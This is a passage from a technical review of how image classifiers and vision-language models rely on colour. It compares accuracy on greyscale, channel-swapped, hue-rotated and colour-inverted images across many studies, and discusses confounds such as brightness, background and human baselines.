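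The networks with the smallest relative losses were trained on more images than the standard ImageNet training set contains. EfficientNet was trained using a collection of 300 million photographs, the ViT was trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and CLIP learned to match 400 million images with their captions. CLIP's small loss is consistent with a finding about its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent images. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) compares the embeddings of artworks with those of their grey versions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, was about 0.90 for one collection and 0.89 for another. How small this shift is depends on how similar the embeddings of unrelated artworks are.

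Two design choices by Burgert and colleagues affect the size of the losses. They picked the photographs on which a ResNet-50 was most confident, apart from some of the airplanes, knives and ovens, which they added by hand. A network's confidence on such clear pictures can fall a long way before its answer changes, so losses on ordinary photographs are probably larger. The 0.5 threshold, however, increases the losses, because it counts some answers as wrong even though the right category is the most probable. When the researchers accepted the most probable category instead, the relative accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 rose from 0.924 to 0.944 and that of ConvNeXtV2 from 0.969 to 0.984.

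Losses are larger on the whole ImageNet validation set, which has 1,000 classes. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), the accuracy of a network trained on noisy images fell from 74.35 to 63.32 per cent on greyscale images, a relative accuracy of 0.85. An adversarially trained network, trained on images with small changes designed to fool it, fell from 66.02 to 49.50 per cent, or 0.75. The choice of photographs does not account for the whole difference, because both networks had unusual training and telling 1,000 classes apart is harder than telling 16 apart.

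Comparisons with people go back to Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, an early version of the 2018 study of human and machine vision. They tested three networks and three people on 16 categories. From colour to greyscale images, accuracy fell by 7.72 percentage points for AlexNet, 3.79 for VGG-16 and 2.90 for GoogLeNet, an average of 4.81. The three people's accuracy fell by 0.47, 1.25 and 3.91 points, an average of 1.88.

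The human figures are much less certain than those for the networks. Each person saw only 640 images in colour and 640 in grey, so the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, and none of the three drops was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. One person lost more accuracy than GoogLeNet. The test images also came from the ImageNet training set, so the networks had been trained on the same photographs in colour, which may have increased their losses in grey. Burgert and colleagues' results from 20 participants are better evidence that people hardly need colour for this task.

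Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used the same conversion to make low-contrast grey images for an experiment with visual noise. They first tested 88 networks on these images and excluded the twelve that scored below 50 per cent, including AlexNet and three adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. For the other 76, accuracy changed very little from colour to grey to low-contrast grey. Because this result excludes the networks that did worst on low-contrast grey images, it understates the loss for networks in general.

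As the berry example showed, a small drop in accuracy on greyscale images does not prove that a network ignores colour, because the network may be able to use shape instead. The network may even still represent colour after the conversion, since Chen and colleagues could read an object's typical colour from the internal features that networks computed for grey images.

### Which classes lose most

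The 16 categories that Geirhos and colleagues used include bears, bicycles, clocks and keyboards, but no food, for which colour should matter most if networks use it as people do. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) tested GoogLeNet on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using greyscale versions of the validation images. They reported the change in score for groups of related classes, so mistaking one fruit for another did not count as an error.

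| Group or class | Change in grey (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Dishes | −67 |
| Fruits | −60 |
| Vegetables | −43 |
| Wheeled vehicles | −3 |
| Structures | −3 |
| Measuring instruments | −1 |
| Seats | 0 |
| Electronic equipment | 0 |
| Lifeboats | −84 |
| Tennis balls | −58 |
| Jack-o'-lanterns | −48 |
| Lipsticks | −42 |

The losses were large for fruit and almost zero for vehicles, as Tanaka and Presnell's work on people would predict. This difference explains how GoogLeNet could lose only 2.90 points in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment but 60 points on fruit. GoogLeNet often mistook the grey food for tableware, cookware, containers, fungi or fish. Some of these errors may have come from bowls and plates in the pictures, which remain easy to recognise in grey.

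Alsallakh and colleagues also examined the training images. The artefacts that lost little accuracy came in many colours, so colour could not help the network much to recognise them. Lifeboats, tennis balls, jack-o'-lanterns and lipsticks lost a lot of accuracy despite their distinctive shapes, and they appeared in particular colours in the training images. This agrees with the two-cue model, in which colour has less weight when it varies within a class. However, the researchers did not vary the colours in training, so other differences between the classes could contribute.

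Four units in an intermediate layer were most relevant to the strawberry class. The most important one responded to red objects, two others to dots and bumps, and the fourth to triangular natural objects. Grey strawberries did not activate the red unit, and the network often misclassified them. The same happened with unripe strawberries in their natural colours.

A drop in accuracy on greyscale images shows that a network relied on colour, but not that relying on it was a mistake. Alsallakh and colleagues point out that green snakes, for example, are hard to tell from other snakes without colour. Whether a lifeboat's colour is a shortcut depends on where people use the network, so the tester needs photographs from there to find out.

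Burgert and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 to compare the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Removing colour did less harm than shuffling small patches for 94.2 per cent of the classes, and less harm than smoothing the texture for 77.6 per cent. The classes they list as unusually dependent on colour include sunglasses, swimsuits, ladles, coffee pots, chains and gongs. A psychologist would not expect these, because none of them has an obvious typical colour.

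One possible reason is that some ImageNet classes overlap. Alsallakh and colleagues point out that "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes for the same object. Even a slight change in the image could switch a network's prediction from one label to the other, and this would count as a loss due to missing colour. Comparing the predictions image by image would reveal such cases, since the new prediction would nearly always be the overlapping class.

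### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on data sets from three fields and tested each network on grey images, using the corrected relative accuracy.

The first field was everyday photographs, with five collections that included flowers, pets and ImageNet itself. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on one of the other collections lost little accuracy on greyscale images. When the researchers instead disrupted shape and texture, leaving mainly colour, accuracy almost vanished. Colour alone therefore identifies few of these objects, although it may help in close cases.

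Networks for medical images depended on colour much more. The researchers used five collections: tissue slides, blood cells, skin lesions, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. Most of the networks lost a large part of their accuracy on greyscale images. Only the chest X-ray network was unaffected, because its images were already grey.

These losses have at least two possible causes. The colour of a skin lesion can be a real sign of disease, while the colour of a tissue slide also depends on the stain the laboratory used. Converting images to greyscale removes both kinds of colour, so a large loss is not enough to tell whether a network uses signs of disease or has learned a shortcut.

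Networks for aerial and satellite images also lost a notable amount of accuracy in all five collections, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that colour is closely related to land cover type, as green is to forest. Texture mattered more here than in the other two fields.

Part of the difference between the fields comes from pretraining. The medical and satellite networks started from random weights, while the main results for everyday photographs came from networks pretrained on ImageNet. When the researchers trained networks for everyday photographs from scratch, they were more sensitive to the loss of colour. Pretraining on ImageNet made the satellite networks less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour, by up to 20 per cent. The broad differences between the fields remained.

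### Unfamiliar grey images and the case of faces

Like the digit networks that had seen only green, a network may fail on grey images because they are unfamiliar, even if the images contain enough information to recognise the object. Subramanian and colleagues describe their grey, low-contrast images as outside the networks' training data.

A colour-trained network may lose accuracy on grey images because of what it learned, or because the images lack information needed for the task. Training a second network on grey images helps separate these possibilities. If it does as well in grey as the first network does in colour, then shape, texture and brightness are enough for the task, and any loss the first network suffers in grey comes from what it learned. Only testing the colour-trained network itself on grey images shows how it behaves on them.

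*What's color got to do with it?* (Bhatta, Mery and colleagues, 2023) tested colour-trained face-recognition networks on pairs of photographs in colour and then on the same pairs in grey. A face-recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers and classifies two photographs as the same person or different people by how similar their lists are. The similarity scores in colour and in grey had a correlation of about 0.97 for one network and 0.96 for a commercial system. The pattern was the same for Black and white men and women.

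They then trained networks from scratch. About 6 per cent of the training photographs were already grey, so they removed these so that the colour networks would learn only from colour photographs. The table gives the average accuracy over five standard tests for networks of 18, 50 and 101 layers, trained with one of two methods.

| Network | Trained and tested in colour | Trained in grey, tested in colour | Trained and tested in grey |
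|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.38% | 96.13% | 96.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.28% | 97.19% | 97.34% |
| ResNet-101 | 97.45% | 97.48% | 97.44% |

Only the smallest network did reliably worse when trained on greyscale images, and by no more than a quarter of a percentage point. Bhatta and colleagues suggest that small networks rely more on simple features such as colour because they have less capacity for complicated ones.

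Faces differ from fruit because one person's skin colour varies a lot between web photographs, depending on the lighting and the camera. To measure this, the researchers used ten photographs of each of 200 people and calculated the average skin colour in each photograph. For each photograph, they checked whether the one closest to it in skin colour showed the same person. With only a few people in the comparison, this happened more often than chance, but the result approached chance as they added people. In the two-cue model, skin colour matches the label too rarely to have much weight.

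The networks appear to have learned this. When the researchers restricted the first layer of ResNet-50 to a single filter, that filter learned to roughly convert the photograph to grey, with weights for red, green and blue similar to those in the luminance formula. Accuracy was 97.25 per cent, almost the same as with the usual 64 filters. Bhatta and colleagues note that colour might be more useful where every photograph has the same lighting and background.

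### Greyscale invariance and overall accuracy

Deng and colleagues tested whether invariance to colour is generally a sign of a good classifier. They used 150 networks for ImageNet classes, 100 trained only on the ImageNet training set and 50 trained with additional images. They calculated each network's effective invariance to greyscale conversion and compared it with its accuracy on the original images. The correlation, for which 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, was 0.900 on the ImageNet validation set and 0.868 on a newer set collected in a similar way. It was 0.940 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, video-game images and other renditions of the same objects. Artists often give objects unusual colours, which may be why the correlation was highest there.

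The relationship also held for a single network across different test sets. Deng and colleagues tested several networks on many versions of ImageNet with blur, noise and other damage, and each network was more accurate on the versions where its effective invariance was higher. Since effective invariance can be measured without labels, they propose using it to estimate how accurate a network will be on new, unlabelled images.

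These correlations do not show that making a network ignore colour would make it more accurate. Additional training data could increase both accuracy and invariance, since the networks that had it tended to score higher on both. The two measures are also mathematically linked, because a network that classifies an image correctly in both colour and grey has given the same answer twice. If it scores 90 per cent in colour and 85 per cent in grey, it must have kept its answer for at least 75 per cent of the images.

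Accuracy and effective invariance are also linked through confidence, because accurate networks tend to be more confident on ordinary photographs and effective invariance rises with confidence. This only partly explains the relationship. When Deng and colleagues rotated images instead of turning them grey, confidence alone tracked accuracy well on the ordinary validation set but less well on harder sets, where effective invariance tracked it better.

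An invariant network isn't necessarily accurate, either. In the berry example, the classifier that ignored colour was less accurate than the one that used it, as long as the link between colour and variety held. To find out whether invariance itself helps, researchers would have to vary a network's dependence on colour while keeping its size and the number of training images the same.

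## Accuracy on images with the wrong colours

A photograph in the wrong colours can contain evidence for another class, whereas a grey one only lacks the evidence from hue. In the berry model, a pointed berry of variety A with its colour missing has log-odds of 1.73 in favour of A, a probability of 85 per cent, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the berry is yellow instead, colour contributes −2.94, which lowers the total to −1.21 and the probability to 23 per cent, so the classifier labels it wrongly.

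Wrong colours are therefore a stronger test than greyscale. A network that relies heavily on colour can still score well on greyscale images, but a wrong colour puts the two cues in conflict, so the network's answer shows which one it relies on more.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the colours of the other classes. Yellow is misleading because variety B is yellow. If neither variety is ever blue, a blue berry's colour gives no reason to prefer one over the other, and the best classifier would treat the berry like a grey one. A real network might not, because it learned nothing about blue in training. With hundreds of classes, almost any new colour will match some other class.

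### Birds, flowers and pets in swapped colours

Singh and colleagues trained networks on photographs in their original colours and tested them on original, grey and channel-swapped versions of the test photographs. Three of their six data sets, STL-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, contain everyday objects and animals. The other three contain bird species, flower species, and breeds of cat and dog. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from random weights.

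| Data set | Classes | Original | Grey | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 10 | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 59.1% | 29.9% | 22.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 40.9% | 19.4% | 15.5% |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| CUB-200 birds | 200 | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |

(The paper's appendix labels this Tiny ImageNet row "STL-10", along with two others. A correctly labelled row for another training method makes the mistake clear.)

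On all six data sets, accuracy was highest in the original colours and lowest in swapped ones. Psychologists found the same order in how quickly people responded. For birds, swapping the colours lowered accuracy by only 6.4 percentage points more than greyscale did, because accuracy in greyscale was already low. This still halved the number of birds that the network got right, compared with greyscale. On STL-10, the number of correct answers fell by about a fifth.

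The differences between data sets are harder to explain. Singh and colleagues noticed that the two sets with the smallest losses also have the fewest classes, which fits the idea that a wrong colour does more harm when there are more classes for it to match. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 and Oxford Flowers have almost the same number, yet the network kept half of its accuracy in grey on CIFAR-100 and less than a fifth on Oxford Flowers. Image size may also matter. STL-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 500 training images per class, but STL-10's images are 96 pixels wide and CIFAR-100's are only 32, which gives the network less information about shape to use when the colour is wrong.

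The swap also changes some photographs more than others. It leaves a grey pixel unchanged, because its red, green and blue values are equal, so a photograph of a grey cat on a white sofa hardly changes. The swap altered the pet photographs least (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.07) and the bird photographs most (0.15). This probably explains some of the gap between pets and birds, but it does not explain the gap between CIFAR-100 and the flowers, which changed by similar amounts (0.12 and 0.13).

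Architecture seemed to matter less than the data. MobileNet-v2 and DenseNet-121, two other convolutional networks, showed a similar pattern across the data sets. BagNet-9 did as well, though it processes an image only as separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot use the outline of a whole object. Like the others, it did worse on swapped images than on grey ones in every data set.

### Effects of pretraining, colour jitter and swapped training images

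Singh and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 in three further ways. First, they fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet. Second, they did the same with colour jitter, which randomly changes the hue, saturation, contrast and brightness of each training image. Third, they fine-tuned with both colour jitter and random channel swaps, then fine-tuned again on the original colours alone.

| Training | Birds: original | Birds: grey | Birds: swapped | Flowers: original | Flowers: grey | Flowers: swapped |
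|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| Pretrained | 77.4% | 31.0% | 17.6% | 97.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Pretrained, jitter | 75.1% | 38.9% | 34.1% | 97.5% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| Pretrained, jitter and swaps | 71.5% | 45.4% | 69.9% | 97.2% | 85.4% | 96.2% |

Pretraining improved every score, and the flower network gained most on altered images. Even without pretraining, it classified flowers in their original colours well, so its accuracy on them rose by only 5 points, compared with 47 points on flowers with swapped colours. Testing only with the original colours would not have shown most of this improvement.

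Training on swapped images nearly closed the gap in accuracy between original and swapped colours for flowers and birds. Accuracy in the original colours barely fell for flowers but dropped from 77.4 to 71.5 per cent for birds, so this training is a poor choice for a classifier that will only be used on birds in their natural colours. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, where accuracy on swapped images rose from 31.5 to 45.8 per cent, still well below the 60.2 per cent for original colours.

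However, the bird network did not learn to ignore colour. It scored 24.5 points lower on grey images than on colour-swapped ones, whereas a network that ignored colour would score the same on all three versions. This may be because a swap preserves differences between colours. A bird with a yellow breast and a blue back still has two contrasting colours after the swap, and the network may have learned to use that contrast without relying on the particular hues. Its training also included the same kind of alteration, so its score on swapped images is weak evidence of how it would handle other unfamiliar colours.

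The effect was fairly durable. The network still did well on colour-swapped bird photographs after a final training stage of 40 passes through the photographs in their original colours. In Park and colleagues' texture experiments, by contrast, a single pass through images with a highly predictive texture undid the benefit of earlier training. Plumage is a less reliable cue than those added textures, which may be why training on the birds' natural colours did not undo the benefit here.

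### ImageNet classes that depend on their colours

In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of channel swaps class by class. They had developed a method that removes as much of an image as possible without changing the network's answer. When they applied it to VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the parts left of school buses were mostly yellow, while the parts left of minivans were mostly edges in no consistent colour. To check whether the network depended on the yellow, they took the validation images it had classified correctly and retested them with two channel swaps, equivalent to hue rotations of 120 and 240 degrees.

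| Class | Images | Still correct (average of two swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Redbone (a hound with a red coat) | 31 | 0% |
| Potpie | 28 | 0% |
| Orange | 35 | 1.4% |
| Rapeseed | 47 | 2.1% |
| Goldfinch | 48 | 3.1% |
| School bus | 42 | 8.3% |
| Minivan | 21 | 83.3% |
| Pickup truck | 28 | 96.4% |
| Weimaraner (a dog with a grey coat) | 44 | 96.6% |
| Sealyham terrier (a dog with a white coat) | 39 | 98.7% |
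| Zebra | 47 | 100% |
| Electric fan | 37 | 100% |

The swaps confirmed the difference between buses and minivans. In 80 of the 1,000 classes, the network misclassified at least three quarters of the images that it had classified correctly before the swaps. Many of the worst-affected classes are foods, as in the greyscale test by Alsallakh and colleagues. The group scores in that test could not show that the network relied on yellow to recognise school buses, because mistaking a school bus for another vehicle did not count as an error.

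Zebras and pickup trucks probably kept their labels for different reasons. Pickup trucks come in many colours, so colour is a weak cue to the class. Zebras are black and white, so swapping the colour channels changes only the landscape around them. Dogs show a similar effect. The breeds that lost nearly all their accuracy, such as the redbone, the Irish terrier and the vizsla, have reddish or golden-brown coats, while the Weimaraner is grey and the Sealyham terrier is white. VGG16 may depend on coat colour just as much for a Weimaraner, but a channel swap cannot test this because it leaves grey fur grey. Tinting the coat brown would be a better test.

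The figures for single classes are also rough. With 31 redbones, a true success rate of up to about 10 per cent would be compatible with seeing no successes. The two swaps gave 71.4 and 95.2 per cent for minivans, but with 21 images this is a difference of five images.

### Rotating the hue in steps

A channel swap moves hues by a third of the colour circle or more, so it does not show how much a smaller shift matters. *The Shape of Events* describes a test that rotated the hue of every ImageNet validation photograph in steps of 36 degrees, giving nine altered versions of each plus the original. The test compared nine ResNet-34 networks that differed only in their training.

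Some of the networks were trained partly to imitate a second network. In two cases, this second network was trained only on recordings from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness but not colour. The researchers later added a network that imitated one trained on outlines. They published averages over all ten versions, including the original. The last column below gives the mean for the nine altered versions only.

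| Training | Original | Grey | Mean of nine rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 62.4% | 60.5% |
| With random noise | 74.4% | 63.3% | 61.3% |
| With added images in altered textures | 72.2% | 62.5% | 61.2% |
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| Partly imitating the event-camera network | 69.7% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| Only imitating the event-camera network | 53.5% | 52.6% | 52.3% |
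| Partly imitating the outline network | 71.1% | 65.1% | 65.5% |

The ordinary network was on average only 2 points less accurate on images with the wrong colours than on images with no colour. That average includes hue rotations of 36 degrees in either direction, which only turn red into orange or pink, so it understates the sharp falls in accuracy at certain other angles. This may explain why Singh and colleagues found larger gaps on STL-10 and pets.

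Networks that preferred shape to texture were not necessarily less dependent on colour. The researchers measured this preference with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The ordinary network chose the shape in 21 per cent of its decisions. Training with altered textures raised this to 43 per cent but hardly changed the results on rotated hues. The adversarially trained network chose the shape most often, in 57 per cent of its decisions, but also lost the most accuracy when the hue changed. The researchers suggest that a network which can no longer use fine texture may rely more on colour.

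Imitating the event-camera network reduced the dependence on colour. The network that only imitated it kept 98 per cent of its accuracy on rotated images, but classified fewer of them correctly than the ordinary network did. The partly imitating network was more useful, because its accuracy on rotated images was 4.4 points higher than the ordinary network's. Training an ordinary network for 300 passes with stronger image augmentation also helped, raising its accuracy on rotated images to 64.0 per cent and reducing the advantage of imitation to 1.8 points.

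Colour can also matter for one task but not for another on the same pictures. In the bachelor's thesis *True Colours*, de Rooij (2026) used a pretrained vision transformer to classify paintings by artist, style and genre (the subject, such as a landscape or a portrait). He kept the transformer's weights fixed and trained a separate simple classifier on its output for each task. He then rotated each painting's hue by a random angle between 20 and 340 degrees.

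At a rotation of 20 degrees, accuracy was about 65 per cent for artist and 55 per cent for style. Both fell as the angle grew, were lowest around 100 degrees and then levelled off near 40 per cent. Accuracy for genre was much more stable. This makes sense because a painter's palette helps to identify the painter, whereas a portrait can still be recognised as a portrait when its colours change.

In the thesis, hue rotation also reduced accuracy less than greyscale conversion did. Accuracy was 42.2 per cent with hue rotation and 40.0 per cent with greyscale for artists, and 39.6 and 35.5 per cent for styles. Singh and colleagues found the opposite order. The small size of the rotations may explain part of the difference, and de Rooij suggests that the transformer had been trained with colour jitter. The figures are weak evidence because most of the paintings tested had also been used to train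 the classifiers, and many were already grey. The difference between genre and the other two tasks is more convincing than the exact percentages.

### Recoloured objects and vision-language models

Vision-language models connect pictures with text, and most can answer questions about a picture. Researchers have tested them with recoloured objects in several ways, which do not all measure the same thing.

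*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports the test closest to ordinary classification. The researchers gave CLIP the names of fruits and had it pick the best match for each picture. Accuracy was 81.0 per cent on a standard test set and 51.3 per cent on a set of fruit in unusual colours. CLIP's prediction for a yellow aubergine, for example, shifted towards yellow classes such as lemon, the kind of error the two-cue model predicts. The researchers attribute the whole loss to colour, but they collected the unusual fruit separately, so other differences between the two sets may have contributed.

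In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models questions whose answers do not depend on colour. They made nine altered versions of each of 493 images by shifting the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole image, only in the part the question was about, or only in the largest part unrelated to the question. A model passed an image only if it answered correctly for the original and every altered version.

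InternVL2.5-78B did best of the 32 models, passing 86.2 per cent of the images. GPT-4o passed 46.2 per cent, or 69.9 per cent when it reasoned in steps before answering. A model passes an image only if it answers correctly on all ten versions, including the original, so GPT-4o's low scores do not mean that colour changed half of its answers. If errors were independent, a model that answered 92.6 per cent of the questions correctly would pass 46 per cent of the images, and one that answered 96.5 per cent correctly would pass 70 per cent. Errors on versions of the same image are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a small difference in accuracy can produce a large difference in the score. Reporting accuracy on the originals separately would show how much of the failure came from recolouring.

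In other tests, the question is about the colour itself. Golovanevsky and colleagues showed three models their images of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either what colour the strawberry in the image is (correct answer "blue") or what colour most strawberries are (correct answer "red").

| Model | "This", normal colour | "This", recoloured | "Most", normal colour | "Most", recoloured |
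|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

The models identified the unusual colours nearly as accurately as the usual ones. But when asked about the colour of strawberries in general, they often gave the colour in the picture, though they answered correctly when the pictured strawberry was red. The test shows that a colour in the picture can override what a model has learned about an object. It does not show whether a model would recognise a blue strawberry, because the question names the object. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 of these recoloured images to study the conflict between pictured and learned colours inside the models, and includes only cases where a model can answer both kinds of question correctly.

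Models do not always report unusual colours so well. On the counterintuitive images in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models named the object's colour correctly only about 30 per cent of the time. Golovanevsky and colleagues searched for images of single objects on white backgrounds, which may have made their question easier.

### Brightness, background and the true label

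One objection to recolouring is that it also changes luminance, sometimes by a lot. Wagner and colleagues used two channel swaps. One turns pure yellow into magenta, which lowers its luminance from 225.9 to 105.3, and the other turns it into cyan, which lowers it to 178.8. A yellow school bus may therefore become much darker, which could itself cause errors.

A simple control is to also test a grey version of the swapped image. If the network does as well on this as on the grey version of the original, the change in brightness probably did not cause the errors. Singh and colleagues did not include this control, so part of the difference between their grey and swapped results may come from brightness. The colour reversal that Geirhos and colleagues used avoids most of this problem.

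Another objection is that the swap Singh and colleagues used also changes the background. A network that fails to recognise a goldfinch among reddish leaves may have depended on the leaves being green. Golovanevsky and colleagues ruled out this explanation by recolouring only the object. Liang and colleagues recoloured the object in some tests and the background in others. Comparing the two would show whether a network depends more on the colour of the object or of the background, but their overall score combines them. Recolouring them separately requires an accurate outline of every object, and a hue shift still has no effect on white or grey objects.

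The hardest objection to answer is that a new colour can change the correct label. A redbone is by definition a red dog, so a blue one arguably has no correct label. People tell bird species apart partly by plumage, so an expert might also fail to name many of the birds in swapped colours. Singh and colleagues did not test people on their images, so the network's score of 6.0 per cent shows that it depended on colour, but not that it did worse than a person would have.

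One reply is to use only colours that occur naturally in the class. Cars can be red or blue, and aubergines can be purple, white or yellow, so the label stays correct. Errors on such images could also occur in practice. But the test becomes easier. If the training images already included cars in every colour, the network will probably do well, and the result will show little about how it would respond to a colour it had never seen. The test is also impossible for classes with only one natural colour, such as the redbone.

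## Accuracy on colour-inverted images

Inversion reverses hue and also swaps light and dark, so a classifier that fails on inverted images may have depended on either. Networks often do very badly on these images, but the swap of light and dark can cause most of the drop in accuracy even when colour plays no part.

### Digits, photographs and traffic signs

Hosseini and colleagues trained convolutional networks on ordinary images and tested them on new images and their negatives. They used MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs in 43 classes, which they also converted to greyscale. The last column of the table gives corrected relative accuracy, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains on negatives. Chance is 10 per cent for the digits and photographs and 3.76 per cent for the signs.

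| Images | Network | Ordinary | Negative | Corrected relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet-5 | 99.2% | 34.7% | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5 layers | 78.2% | 38.6% | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8 layers | 83.2% | 46.2% | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 9 layers | 84.0% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| Traffic signs, colour | 8 layers | 98.5% | 12.7% | 0.09 |
| Traffic signs, greyscale | 8 layers | 98.1% | 12.3% | 0.09 |

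Traffic signs have standard colours, but wrong hues are not needed to explain the failure on colour negatives. The network trained and tested on greyscale signs did just as badly on negatives, and its images had no hue to reverse. Swapping light and dark was enough to remove nearly all of its accuracy. A drop on colour negatives is therefore not evidence of a colour shortcut unless another test rules out the change in brightness as the cause.

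The comparison does not prove that the colour network ignored hue. If swapping light and dark alone reduces accuracy to about 12 per cent, wrong hues can hardly reduce it further, so a network that relied on red borders could get the same score as one that ignored them. Inverting a grey image also changes its overall brightness, so a sign photographed at dusk becomes a bright picture. The experiment does not separate the effect of this change from the effect of reversing the edges.

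Ten people matched samples of the same signs to a chart of the classes, without knowing that some of the images were negatives. Inverting the images lowered their accuracy from 98.5 to 97.3 per cent for colour signs and from 98.0 to 96.4 per cent for grey ones, so the outlines and symbols that survive inversion are enough to identify nearly all the signs. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that people look for whatever feature distinguishes one class from the rest, such as the octagonal outline that only one sign has. The chart made this easier by letting participants compare the classes side by side.

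### How reversed edges affect a network

The first layer of a convolutional network consists of small filters that multiply neighbouring pixel values by learned weights and add up the results. For example, a filter with weights of −1 and +1 outputs 0.6 for two neighbouring pixels with values of 0.2 and 0.8. Inverting the image changes the values to 0.8 and 0.2, so the output becomes −0.6, which a rectified linear unit turns into zero. A filter with the opposite weights would output 0.6 for the inverted image. If every training digit is light on a dark background, the network sees no examples from which it could learn that the two filters can indicate the same shape.

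In *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built pairs of opposite filters, modelled on cells in the retina, into a network. An "on" filter has positive weights in its centre that sum to 1 and negative weights around them that sum to −1. An "off" filter has the same weights with their signs reversed. Because each filter's weights sum to zero, the on filter gives the same output for a colour-inverted image as the off filter gives for the original.

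One network splits some of its early layers into two pathways and adds the output of one fixed filter to each, without increasing the number of trainable parameters. After training on ordinary MNIST digits, it scored 93.9 per cent on negatives, compared with 29.0 per cent for a standard network. Both scored 99.1 per cent on the originals. A network with a similar filter of only one sign scored 35.7 per cent on negatives, which suggests that the pairing matters. The remaining gap of about five points probably arises because the network also has ordinary filters and because inverting the image swaps the signals in the two pathways, which the later layers do not have to treat alike.

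In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Le and Kayal (2020) worked with colour photographs and made the first layer ignore the direction of an edge. Each edge unit subtracts the local average from the red, green and blue channels, applies the same filter to each channel, and adds the absolute values of the three results with positive weights. Inverting the colours changes only the sign of each result, so the sum stays the same.

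They compared networks with and without these units on CIFAR-10, and also trained some of them on randomly colour-shifted images. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| Network | Original | Negative | Colour-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| Trained with colour shifts | 82.3% | 51.3% | 80.5% |
| Edge units | 77.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| Edge units, trained with colour shifts | 81.1% | 81.1% | 80.4% |

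After training with colour shifts, the network was almost insensitive to them but still lost more than a third of its accuracy on negatives. The same happened with a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which scored 48.6 per cent on the originals, 46.7 per cent on colour-shifted images and 19.7 per cent on negatives. This extends the result for grey traffic signs to colour photographs, since a network can tolerate wrong colours and still fail when light and dark are swapped.

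The edge units nearly removed the loss of accuracy on negatives. On CIFAR-10 their outputs were almost identical for an image and its negative, so the remaining drop of 1.2 points is unexplained. However, the units reduced accuracy on the originals by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on Tiny ImageNet, because they discard absolute colour. Le and Kayal suggest that some of the lost accuracy may have come from spurious colour cues, such as blue for ships and aeroplanes. They did not test this on photographs in which those cues fail.

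Geirhos and colleagues tested people and three ImageNet networks on photographs with reversed colours but preserved luminance. The networks classified these images about as accurately as people did, and the researchers describe the change as comparatively minor, like conversion to greyscale. They did not test negatives of the same photographs. Their 16 broad categories also included no food, so reversing colours could have a larger effect on other categories.

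### Reversed hue and reversed brightness in faces

*Perception and Recognition of Normal and Negative Faces* (Kemp, Pike and colleagues, 1996) reports three experiments in which reversing luminance made faces harder to recognise, while reversing hue did not. Psychologists disagree about why reversed luminance has this effect. Kemp and colleagues concluded that the main reason is shading. A negative contains a pattern of light and shadow that no real face could produce, which makes its three-dimensional shape hard to perceive. Others put more weight on pigmentation, since dark hair becomes light and light skin becomes dark.

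Neither explanation easily accounts for the benefit of restoring only the eye region, because most of the face still has the wrong shading and pigmentation. In the experiment by Sormaz and colleagues, restoring the forehead, nose or mouth gave no reliable improvement. They discuss a proposal by Gilad, Meng and Sinha that the eyes are darker than the surrounding skin in almost any lighting, so the direction of this contrast reliably indicates a face. If so, a classifier's sensitivity to contrast polarity may reflect a regularity that holds in nearly every photograph it will receive, and is not necessarily a fault.

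### Variety in the training images

The CIFAR-10 networks kept about half of their above-chance accuracy on colour-inverted images, far more than the traffic-sign networks. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to the variation in colour within each CIFAR-10 class. Traffic signs of one class look much alike, so training exposes a network to few unusual colours or brightness levels.

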